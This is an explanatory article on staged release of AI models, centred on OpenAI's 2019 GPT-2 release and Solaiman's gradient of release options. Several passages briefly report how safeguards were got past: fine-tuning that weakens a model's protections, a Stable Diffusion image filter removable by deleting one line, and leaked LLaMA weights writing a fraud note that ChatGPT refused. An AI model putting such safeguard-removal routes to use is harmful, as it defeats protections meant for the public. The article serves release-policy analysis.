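# Staged release of AI models: from GPT-2 to the range of release options

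## How OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages

Staged release means making an AI model, or a family of models, available in steps, with time between them to study the effects. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-writing program from OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 in four versions over nine months, the smallest first and the most capable last, because it feared misuse of the larger ones. The release started a long argument about how developers should publish AI models. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023) describes staging as one option on a scale from keeping a model entirely private to publishing everything about it.

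### Weights, and why publishing them is final

A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a text. It generates text by adding the predicted word and then predicting again. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts repeatedly to improve them. These numbers are also called parameters, and how many a model has is a rough measure of its size, so "124M" means a model with 124 million parameters. The weights can be stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run, copy and alter the model.

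The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. This costs far less than building a model from scratch. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post that announced GPT-2, gives a simple example. After fine-tuning on Amazon product reviews, the model could write new reviews based on inputs such as the star rating. This ability is useful for demonstrations, but it is just as useful to anyone who sells fake reviews.

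A developer cannot take back published weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a fault for every user at once, whereas a fix to downloaded weights reaches only those who choose to install it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. When OpenAI published its first downloadable models since GPT-2, it acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it can neither add protections nor revoke access if attackers retrain the weights for harm.

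GPT-2 had no safeguards that users could remove, since OpenAI had not trained it to refuse anything. The worry in 2019 was about what the model itself could write. But its release was also irreversible, which explains the appeal of releasing it in stages. If the release of the smallest version had gone badly, OpenAI could not have recalled it, but it could have withheld the larger ones.

### The February decision

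On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. The model was trained on the text of 8 million web pages and could continue a given opening in a matching style for a page or more. OpenAI estimated that about half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects, such as Brexit and Miley Cyrus. It did poorly on technical subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It also set records on several language tests without being trained for them. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reading, it scored 70.7%, compared with the previous record of 63.7% and human scores above 92%. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of training a model of the same class at around $20.

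OpenAI named four malicious uses that it could foresee:

- misleading news articles
- impersonation of other people online
- abusive or faked posts for social media, produced automatically
- spam and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords and the like

These kinds of wrongdoing already existed, but OpenAI was concerned that programs like GPT-2 would make them cheaper. A disinformation campaign, for example, would need fewer people to write its material.

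In February, OpenAI released only the 124M model, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text with the model. It withheld the weights of the larger models, the training code and the dataset. Withholding the training code and dataset was consistent with the company's reasoning, because a group with enough computing power could have used them to train its own GPT-2.

OpenAI did not expect its results to stay secret. It wrote that some researchers could already reproduce them, and claimed only that its policy would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction among academic language researchers, who were used to sharing their models,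 as largely negative.

### From a single refusal to a method

The February post gave no schedule for further releases. OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, and did not mention releasing larger versions in the meantime. The term "staged release" first appeared in a May update to the post, when OpenAI released the second model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own long report on the episode, describes a process that was staged from the start, with the February model as its first step. OpenAI may have planned it that way internally, but its public statements in February look more like a refusal to release the larger models, which it replaced with staged release three months later.

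The May update defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The purpose was to let people assess the models, discuss their implications for society and examine the effects after each stage. The four GPT-2s were separate models of the same design, and each public release made a larger one available to everyone. People now often use "staged release" to mean giving a model to progressively larger groups of users, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does.

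Solaiman and colleagues state that they staged the release by size on the assumption that larger models tend to perform better, including by producing coherent text more reliably. If so, a smaller model is a less dangerous version of the larger ones, and findings about it can guide decisions about the next size up. They hoped the delay would also give other researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to become more wary of what it reads.

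The releases ran as follows.

| Month (2019) | Model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355M | Sample outputs from all four models; part of the training data; a baseline method for detecting generated text |
| August | 774M | First version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues; a template agreement for sharing models |
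| November | 1.5B | Updated report; a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI first announced the three smaller models as having 117M, 345M and 762M parameters. According to the notes to the *gpt 2* code repository, these counts were wrong.

The May release included about 250,000 sample texts for each combination of model and settings. Researchers could use them to study the two largest models' writing, and try to detect it, without having either model.

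May is also when OpenAI came closest to explaining how it decided. For the 355M model it said it had considered, among other things:

- how easily various users could get coherent text out of each size of model
- the role of humans in producing the text
- how likely other groups were to replicate the model (train one of similar ability themselves) and publish it, and when
- evidence of actual use, plus experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe
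- proofs of concept, such as the review generator
- the strength of demand for beneficial uses
- the views of stakeholders and outside experts

OpenAI gave no ranking of these factors and no threshold for any of them, and it said it was still uncertain about some. It concluded that the 355M model carried more risk of misuse than the 124M model but substantially less than the 1.5B model, and that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355M one.

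Replication differs from most of the other factors on that list, which concern how much harm or good a model might do. The chance that others will replicate a model affects how much a developer achieves by withholding it. The case for withholding gets weaker the longer the developer waits, whatever the model can do. A company that gives this factor much weight will usually end up publishing if others are working on the same thing.

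In August, with the 774M model out, OpenAI said it planned to release the full version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model might change its plans. It did not say in advance how serious a finding or how much misuse would stop the release.

When OpenAI published the 1.5B model in November, it acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August. It finished the sequence anyway, partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Solaiman and colleagues give more substantive reasons for confidence. They had found minimal evidence of misuse, seen the smaller models put to good use, and learned from partners and from discussions across the field. Still, because larger models were already available, the last step can have provided only modest protection.

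The staging applied mainly to the weights. Solaiman and colleagues' timeline lists the release of part of the training data in May, but no release of the rest.

### Lending the model to partners

Studying the effects of a small model says only so much about a larger one, and OpenAI's second mechanism was meant to fill that gap. In partnership-based sharing, a developer gives an unreleased model to chosen research groups under a legal agreement. From May, OpenAI shared the two largest versions of GPT-2 in this way while the public had nothing above 355M. Solaiman and colleagues name four partners:

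- Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon developed "bias probes", inputs designed to bring out a model's prejudices.
- The University of Texas at Austin examined whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning on specialised material.

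Some partners received the model itself for non-commercial research. OpenAI also offered a secure interface that let a partner generate text from the larger models without needing the weights.

The agreement allowed a partner to use the model only for internal research, and only for purposes written into its own copy of the contract. The partner could not pass the model on, use it commercially or publish derivative works without permission. It had to report progress every four weeks and deliver a written summary at the end. OpenAI's liability was tightly limited but the partner's was unlimited, which is a large risk for a university to accept. The licence expired with the evaluation period, and either side could end it earlier on 30 days' notice. A public download rules out this sort of control, although a contract cannot retrieve a file that has leaked.

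Partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. A reasonable argument for this clause is that a paper on how extremists might use GPT-2 could also serve as instructions. But the clause also gave OpenAI a veto over the publication of outside research into its own product, and the published summary of the terms mentions no independent party to decide what counts as a safety ground. Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI used the veto, but its existence is still a drawback for outsiders who want to rely on partners' findings as independent evidence.

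Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the partnerships. Every agreement took detailed negotiation, and the process ended with four partners. To make sharing easier to scale, they suggest vetting researchers once and then admitting them to several models on the same terms, much as genomics researchers handle requests for sensitive data. However, each additional partner raises the chance of a hack or a leak. Private sharing among selected institutions could also be unfair to scientists with little computing power, who depend on what others share because large models are expensive to train, and who could fall further behind. They also warn of conflicts of interest where the parties have commercial stakes. These problems are hard to solve together, because admitting more researchers would make access fairer but the weights harder to protect.

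In August, OpenAI nevertheless said that staged release and partnerships together were likely to be a foundation of responsible publication in AI. It also published the template to give other organisations a starting point, although Solaiman and colleagues had concluded from OpenAI's negotiations that no standard approach to sharing would fit every case.

### The three recommendations

Solaiman and colleagues end with advice for AI developers. They first ask for frameworks for weighing a release's harms and benefits, which they had found difficult to weigh before publication. They also want people from several disciplines involved when a system has effects beyond the AI community. OpenAI had begun work on publication norms in June with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and research groups, but the project had published nothing by November.

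The second recommendation is to build infrastructure for distributed risk analysis, so that outsiders can study a model before the public has it. The template agreement was a first contribution, and the report lists scale, security and fairness as problems that still needed work. It also describes a similar approach at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, whose researchers gave colleagues early access to GROVER, a model that writes news articles.

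Finally, they want AI organisations to talk to one another before they publish. Labs tend to keep results private until the paper is out, and this secrecy had hampered OpenAI. Before February it did not know whether or how soon others would release similar systems, and afterwards it could learn little about how far attempts at replication had got. Yet OpenAI said it was weighing the likelihood and timing of replication, among other factors. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it described the conversations as awkward because they touched on proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to call.

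## The argument for staging, tested on GPT-2

OpenAI never set out its case for staging as a formal argument, but the reasons it gave during 2019 amount to five claims:

1. The risk of misuse grows with the size of the model.
2. Experience with a smaller model tells the developer about the larger one.
3. Nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the interval.
4. Somebody uses the interval to build defences.
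5. The delay costs less than it saves.

Waiting can help either because the developer learns from the small model or because people build defences. The argument needs only one of these to be true, but it needs all its other premises. If small models were as dangerous as large ones, releasing them first would achieve nothing, and if a rival published an equal model a week later, there would be too little time to learn or build defences.

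### Size and the risk of misuse

OpenAI's partners at Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, tested whether readers believe what GPT-2 writes, which is one part of the risk. In their first survey, which OpenAI reported in August 2019, 72% of one group of respondents judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had generated samples and chosen among them, as a disinformation team might, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

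A later survey compared three sizes of GPT-2 on a credibility score out of 10. OpenAI reported averages of 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. Each step roughly doubles the number of parameters, but the first raised the score by 0.65 points and the second by only 0.19. OpenAI said the small second gain made it more inclined to release the full model.

So credibility grew with model size, but only slightly at the top of the range. By this measure, OpenAI had already released most of the improvement in August, and the 1.5B model it held back until November scored only 0.19 points higher. But an average score may miss some of what matters to a propagandist. A model that produces a usable article nine times in ten saves more labour than one that does so five times in ten, even if their best articles are equally convincing.

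Risk also depends on more than a model's size. The terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 models on material from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism), and the resulting models could generate propaganda for each. This showed that such misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group was doing it or that the propaganda would persuade anyone. But because users can fine-tune small models too, a developer who ranks its models by size alone will overlook what users can add to them.

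### What the smaller models could teach

While the smaller models were public, OpenAI watched online communities for signs that people were misusing them. Solaiman and colleagues sort the possible culprits into three tiers:

- people with little skill or money, who may have ideological motives or may just be curious
- people with moderate programming skills and resources, who could build a malicious product such as a tool for web spam
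- "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones, that pursue a long-term agenda

The monitoring found discussion of misuse but no actual misuse. A few people publicly stated plans for misuse. Most people who discussed the idea showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had died down by the May release, so Solaiman and colleagues attributed it to the press coverage in February. In November OpenAI mentioned some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had found no code or documentation for doing so.

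This is useful evidence about the two lower tiers, whose members often organise in public forums, but it provides very little information about the top tier, whose members are best equipped to misuse the model. State-backed groups do not post their plans where a company can read them, and generated text carries no label, so a competent campaign would look like ordinary posts by many different people. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that they knew of several governments experimenting with GPT-2 and other language models.

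Another difficulty is that reasoning from a small model to a large one worked much less well across generations than within the GPT-2 family. Within the family it worked tolerably well, as the 774M model's credibility score was a good guide to the 1.5B model's. Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, looked back on it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with far better systems. He also thinks that they became common only once products like ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use. Nobody could have learned that by watching people download GPT-2, which took some programming skill to run.

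### How long the head start lasted

Two of the attempts to replicate GPT-2 show how little it took, and how much depended on individual choices.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money on the project. Google donated the expensive part, about a week on a large cluster of its AI chips. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he announced that he would publish his model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. Solaiman and colleagues record that he then changed his mind and did not publish it.

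Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, made the opposite choice and published the weights of a 1.5B model in August 2019, soon after OpenAI had released its 774M version. Google again provided the computing. *OpenGPT-2*, the paper they wrote with colleagues, valued it at about $50,000. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the mistaken assumption that replication was difficult.

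According to OpenAI's August post, other developers also held back. Hugging Face declined to release the large GPT-2, and AI21 Labs published only a 345M version of its own text generator. But one developer publishing a comparable model is enough to end the interval. For more than two of the nine months, anybody could download a model roughly as capable as the one OpenAI was withholding.

Willison (2026) quotes figures from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who puts the original training of GPT-2 at about $43,000 and says he can now beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. (The $20 estimate from 2024 was for the smallest GPT-2.) At that rate, the price of a replica halves in about nine months, the length of OpenAI's whole release. The trend hardly mattered in 2019, because students could already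 get $50,000 of donated computing, but it matters more for a model that only a few companies can afford to train.

For current models, the equivalent limit is the time it takes someone to publish weights as capable as the best closed model. Raschka (2026) gives the newest estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measuring the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models. The gap had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and several earlier flagship models were roughly two to six months behind at launch.

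Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026, on an index that combines many tests; its estimate in October 2025, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists, was about three. In cyber skills the lag seems to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models for Epoch AI in October 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for models released through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

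These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score earlier with unreleased models, so a developer that begins its study before any release has more time than the public dates suggest.

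Even so, a nine-month sequence like GPT-2's would probably last longer than a leading model's head start does today. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. The shortest of these projects would fit into a three-month stage, but many would not. A leak can leave even less time for this research. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release.

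### Whether the time produced defences

The defence OpenAI worked on most was automatic detection of generated text. How well detection works depends on the model's size and on how the user samples words from it.

At each step a language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the generating program draws one at random. The program can draw from the full list or from only the 40 most probable words. The second setting, called top-k 40, makes the text more coherent but leaves a statistical trace, because rare words almost disappear. Nucleus sampling instead draws from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, so the group is smaller when a few words hold most of the probability.

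Solaiman and colleagues first tried a simple detector that counts single words and pairs of words. On a test set that was half human and half generated, where guessing would score 50%, it got these results:

| Model | Full list | Top-k 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88% | 97% |
| 1.5B | 74% | 93% |

Text from larger models is harder to detect, and a user can make detection much harder by changing one setting. Fine-tuning also makes detection harder. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without updating the detection method, accuracy dropped to 76%.

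By November OpenAI had a better detector, which identified the 1.5B model's text about 95% of the time. Text from nucleus sampling was the hardest to classify, but a detector trained on it also did well on text from other sampling methods. OpenAI still considered 95% too low for a detector to work alone. For example, if 1% of a site's million posts were synthetic and the detector were right 95% of the time on both synthetic and human posts, it would correctly flag 9,500 synthetic posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. Only about 16% of the flagged posts would be synthetic.

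In general, if a share *p* of posts is synthetic and the detector has accuracy *a* on both kinds, the share of flagged posts that are really synthetic is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). With *p* at 1%, this gives:

| Accuracy | Synthetic posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Flagged posts that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

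In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. On these assumptions, that is about the level at which most accusations become correct. Testing on half synthetic and half human text makes a detector look far more useful than it would be on a site where synthetic posts are rare.

A weak detector can still help an investigator who looks at whole accounts. At 95% accuracy, it would flag about one in 20 of a human's posts and about 19 in 20 of a program's, if its mistakes were independent of one another. They probably are not, since it may repeatedly flag a person with an unusual style. The Middlebury researchers concluded that detection worked poorly on their synthetic propaganda but could give experts reasonable suspicion that somebody was generating text.

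The interval produced defensive work but no dependable defence. The timing was also awkward, because OpenAI published its best detector with the 1.5B model rather than some months before it. Publishing the detector also let attackers test their text against it, a drawback OpenAI accepted in order to help researchers.

AISI now treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In cyber security, this can include finding and fixing particular flaws, which stay fixed whoever gets the model later, but there are few such lasting fixes for disinformation.

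### What the delay cost

Clark recalls that some people in 2019 saw OpenAI's partial release as strange marketing for a trinket. Others took it as an offensive break with academic norms, made worse by the "Open" in the company's name. Still others saw it as the work of young people making claims about a world they did not understand.

The charge of hype has some merit. Clark concedes that OpenAI did not run enough experiments to support its claims about each malicious use it had named. It ran none on impersonation, for example. The Cornell surveys supplied evidence on news articles, but only after the company had made its decision and the headlines had appeared.

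The loss of reproducibility is easier to document. Gokaslan and colleagues could not tell whether they had filtered their training data the same way OpenAI had, because OpenAI had not published its criteria and several attempts to contact GPT-2's developers failed. Leahy had to guess at parts of the training procedure. OpenAI responded to the general complaint by forming partnerships and publishing samples of GPT-2's output. These helped researchers who wanted to study the model's text much more than those who wanted to check how OpenAI had built it.

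Another objection was that withholding a model weakens defences against machine-written text. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built the news generator GROVER, found that the best detector of GROVER's articles was GROVER itself, with 92% accuracy compared with 73% for the best alternative. They concluded that publishing strong generators was important, although they too withheld their largest versions at first. Gokaslan and colleagues gave the same reason for publishing their replica of GPT-2.

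In August OpenAI called the GROVER team's approach promising, but OpenAI's own November detector weakened the case for release because it was built from RoBERTa, a model that is not designed to generate text and has a different architecture from GPT-2. Training the detector required a large amount of GPT-2's output, which a developer can publish without publishing the weights. The case for release still has some merit when attackers fine-tune the model, because defenders without the weights cannot produce the altered text they need to practise on.

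Clark raises a drawback that the critics had not stressed. He suspects that the slow release encouraged people to replicate GPT-2 to prove OpenAI wrong, and that they would have made fewer copies if OpenAI had just published the model. The Brown team's subtitle, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", is consistent with this. GROVER, which is also on Clark's list of examples, fits less well, since its developers adopted a staged release themselves. There is no way to know how many replicas people would have made if they could already download the model.

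He is more categorical about falling costs, and argues that nobody can control a technology that gets more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. This is a good argument against trying to withhold GPT-2 permanently. But OpenAI wanted a delay of some months, which cheaper training shortens but does not make impossible.

OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse. Staging may have prevented it, but GPT-2 may also have been too weak to be worth misusing, or people may have misused it where OpenAI could not see them. Clark's account favours the view that GPT-2 was too weak, at least for large-scale misuse, and the monitoring could not rule out hidden misuse. Identifying the effect of staging would require knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

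The closest thing to a test happened by accident in August, when the Brown replica made a 1.5B model public without any further stages. In November, OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse. Two months is a short trial, and the monitoring had the same blind spots as before, but if withholding the full model had been keeping misuse down, some should have begun to appear.

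## The gradient of release options

When OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, it was mainly choosing which model sizes to publish and when. A developer also has to decide which parts of a system to publish and how people will access them. Irene Solaiman, first author of OpenAI's long report on GPT-2, wrote *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* while at Hugging Face. The paper places release options on a scale instead of treating models as either open or closed.

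### What a developer can release

Solaiman sorts the parts of an AI system into three groups:

- the model itself, meaning its weights and the ability to query, adapt or examine it
- components for risk analysis, such as the training data, test results, documentation and information about the people whose feedback shaped the model
- components for replication, such as a technical paper on the training process, the training code, its settings and the measurements from the training run

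She groups the components by their most obvious use, but the groups overlap. She puts training data under risk analysis because outsiders can search it for biased or private material, though it is also needed to rebuild the same model.

Developers withhold components for mixed reasons. Solaiman lists intellectual property, consent and privacy as reasons to withhold the components used for risk analysis, and competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons to withhold those used for replication. A company that withholds its training code for safety therefore also protects its commercial position, and outsiders will struggle to tell which motive mattered more.

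### The six levels

The scale itself concerns access to the model and runs from fully closed to fully open.

| Level | Example | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Gopher, a language model from DeepMind | Read what the developer chooses to announce | Everything, including whether anyone knows the model exists |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 | Use whatever is out so far | The timing and content of later stages |
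| Hosted | Midjourney, an image generator | Enter requests through a simple interface | The model, its filters and its users' accounts |
| API | GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2 | Send requests from their own programs; sometimes fine-tune | The same, plus limits on how much each user can generate |
| Downloadable | OPT-175B, a language model from Meta | Run, study and alter the weights | The components it withheld; licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
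| Fully open | BLOOM, a language model from the research community BigScience | All of this, plus study the training data and code | Almost nothing |

In practice, API access allows more research than hosted access. Someone typing into a web page can try a few dozen requests, while a program can send thousands and compare the answers. EleutherAI, a research collective, used its testing software to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. The developer can still end either kind of access. Meta withdrew the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation.

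At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, developers also choose whether access is public or gated, meaning limited to approved people. Fully open systems are public by definition. Gating works best when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can then revoke access.

Solaiman's central trade-off is that more open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and research, but their risks are harder to control. This trade-off applies more to the general public than to a particular auditor. OpenAI's partners, for instance, could study the full GPT-2 before the public could misuse it. Solaiman also considers the concentration of power in large companies, unequal performance and social harm, malicious use, accountability when a system hurts someone, and the value judgements in deciding what to block.

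### Releases from 2018 to 2022, and since

Solaiman also used the scale to survey five years of releases. She took prominent generative systems from existing projects that track and evaluate models, and classified each by how its developer first released it. She left out fine-tuned and updated versions. One chart plots language models by date, size and release method, and another adds systems that produce images, audio and video.

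Until GPT-2, developers mostly released their systems openly. Afterwards it became more common to close language models or limit access to them. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind, which have the same parent company, had the most closed systems. OpenAI restricted access without closing it off completely more often than any other company. The most open systems generally came from smaller groups founded to be open.

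Solaiman says the survey shows trends and is not exhaustive. Because there is no standard way to compare an image generator's ability with a language model's, the chart of all systems treats them as equally capable. Classifying systems by their first release also hides later changes, so GPT-2 counts as staged although anyone can now download it. A survey of publicised systems probably undercounts fully closed ones, since some are unknown outside their developers.

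The survey also cannot show why the trend occurred, or whether GPT-2, which came before it, was a cause. Solaiman suggests that powerful models may need more thought and stronger safeguards, but they also became more commercially valuable over the same years.

Since then, very capable models have become downloadable again. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, cites Meta's Llama models and China's DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as models that companies shared after investing heavily in them. He adds that many firms open only some components, and only under certain conditions. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a still larger open-weight model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That is more than 460 times the six billion that roughly marked the open end in Solaiman's survey, though the comparison somewhat overstates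 the difference because models of Kimi K3's type use only part of their weights for each word. The strongest models are still closed, with open-weight ones a few months behind, but size no longer predicts whether a developer will publish the weights.

### Three ways to stage a release

Staged release fits awkwardly on the scale. The other five levels describe what outsiders can do with a model at a given moment, whereas staging describes how that changes over time. Partway through GPT-2's release, some sizes were downloadable and others were gated. Even GPT-2 does not fit Solaiman's definition neatly, because she says staging takes place over a predetermined time and OpenAI began without a schedule.

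The stages of GPT-2's release differed in the size of the model. A developer can instead keep the same model and change the kind of access at each stage, or begin with a chosen group of users, as Anthropic did with its model Claude Mythos in 2026.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, is a recent case of staging by type of access. Moonshot AI released it in its apps and API on 23 October 2026, promised the weights by 4 November, and released them that day. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that they were on Hugging Face. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* had described the model as open-weight from the start. Maier observed at the time that, until the weights appeared, this was only an intention and nobody outside the company could check the model's test results.

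Moonshot had already tried to make the model less dangerous before launch. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above Kimi K3's 33%. Removing the material before launch makes sense because published weights can't be recalled. But 12 days leave little time to learn from hosted use, and announcing the date in advance makes it more awkward to act on bad news.

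The three methods also produce different evidence. Staging by size lets outsiders examine a model's weights in full, but that model is weaker than the one that worries the developer. Staging by access tests the model that worries the developer, though only with safeguards in place, so it reveals little about what people will do once they can fine-tune it. Starting with a chosen group can test the same model without those safeguards, but trusted users are unlikely to behave like the people a developer fears. A cautious developer would therefore want to combine the methods, which takes longer.

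### When gated weights escape

Staged release works only if the developer can keep each stage closed until it is ready for the next. Solaiman warns that gating is unreliable for downloadable models because the developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share the weights. The leaks of Stable Diffusion in 2022 and LLaMA in 2023 support this warning.

Stability AI staged the release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in two ways. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* describes the first stage as a hosted model, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* also offered the weights to researchers granted access. Meanwhile, more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day. The weights then reportedly leaked on the message board 4chan, where users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the incident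 to 17 August 2022.

The public release followed on 22 August, when Willison (2022) announced it to his readers in *22nd August 2022*. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion Gets Public Release* places the release to researchers earlier that month, so the gated stage lasted at most three weeks, and the leak cut it short by at least five days. Solaiman's figure of 12 days between the hosted release and the leak fits these dates only if hosted access began by about 5 August.

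The leak probably did little to weaken protection against misuse such as deepfakes, because Stability AI released the model publicly a few days later. The release, announced in *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, came with a licence that set conditions on use and a filter for unwanted images, but users could adjust the filter. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that users could remove it by deleting a single line of code.

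The leak of LLaMA mattered more, because Meta was giving this language model only to researchers it approved case by case. Meta announced the model in February 2023, and Seger and colleagues date the leak to a week later. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley gave a roughly consistent account in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023), writing that the full model appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent "within days". They called the leak predictable and asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted environment on its own servers.

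The senators were particularly worried about fraud. ChatGPT refused a request to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA complied. The actual uses the senators could cite four months after the release were milder, such as writing Tinder profiles, so their letter is better evidence that gating failed than that the failure did much harm.

Users of an API never receive the model's weights, so they cannot share them, but they also cannot do research that requires the weights.

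### What a single scale leaves out

Solaiman says that her scale does not capture all the components of a release. For example, two models can both count as downloadable even if one developer publishes only the weights and the other also publishes most of the training data and code. Seger and colleagues therefore want a finer scale for releases loosely called open source, which include both ungated downloadable models and fully open ones.

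Anyone who has a model's weights and architecture (the code that specifies its structure) can use and fine-tune it, because the remaining code needed to run it is easy to write. Training code without weights helps only those who can afford to train a model themselves. Publishing the code that cleaned and labelled the data makes the training easier for them. A developer who wants to prevent misuse therefore gains much more by withholding the weights than by withholding the code that runs them.

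The scale also says nothing about whether people can afford or manage to use what a developer has released. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, separate availability, which is whether a component is out, from accessibility, which is whether people can actually use it. They divide accessibility into three parts:

- resourcing: the hardware and money that using the model takes
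- technical usability: interfaces, APIs, licences and the skills a user needs
- utility: what a user can get from it, such as the languages it handles and how much text it can take in

To test this, they compared four leading models of early 2025. Their prices are per million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Weights | Chips needed to run it yourself | Price of output through an API |
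|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Downloadable | $200,000–300,000 | $16 |
| DeepSeek v3 | Downloadable | $256,000 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | Not possible | $30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | Not possible | $15 |

Anyone without a few hundred thousand dollars had to use Llama as a hosted model, like GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek, and it cost slightly more than Claude. All four had a chat interface, an API and some form of fine-tuning. The main differences in utility were that GPT-4 and Claude accepted images and that DeepSeek handled far more languages than Llama's eight.

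Hardware has become a bigger obstacle as models have grown. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, fill 2.8 terabytes. Holding them would take 20 of the chips in the DeepSeek estimate, or about $640,000 at the same prices. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve both the number of chips and the cost. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to international development, arguing that an openly licensed system can remain out of reach for most people when the data, computing power and expertise are concentrated elsewhere.

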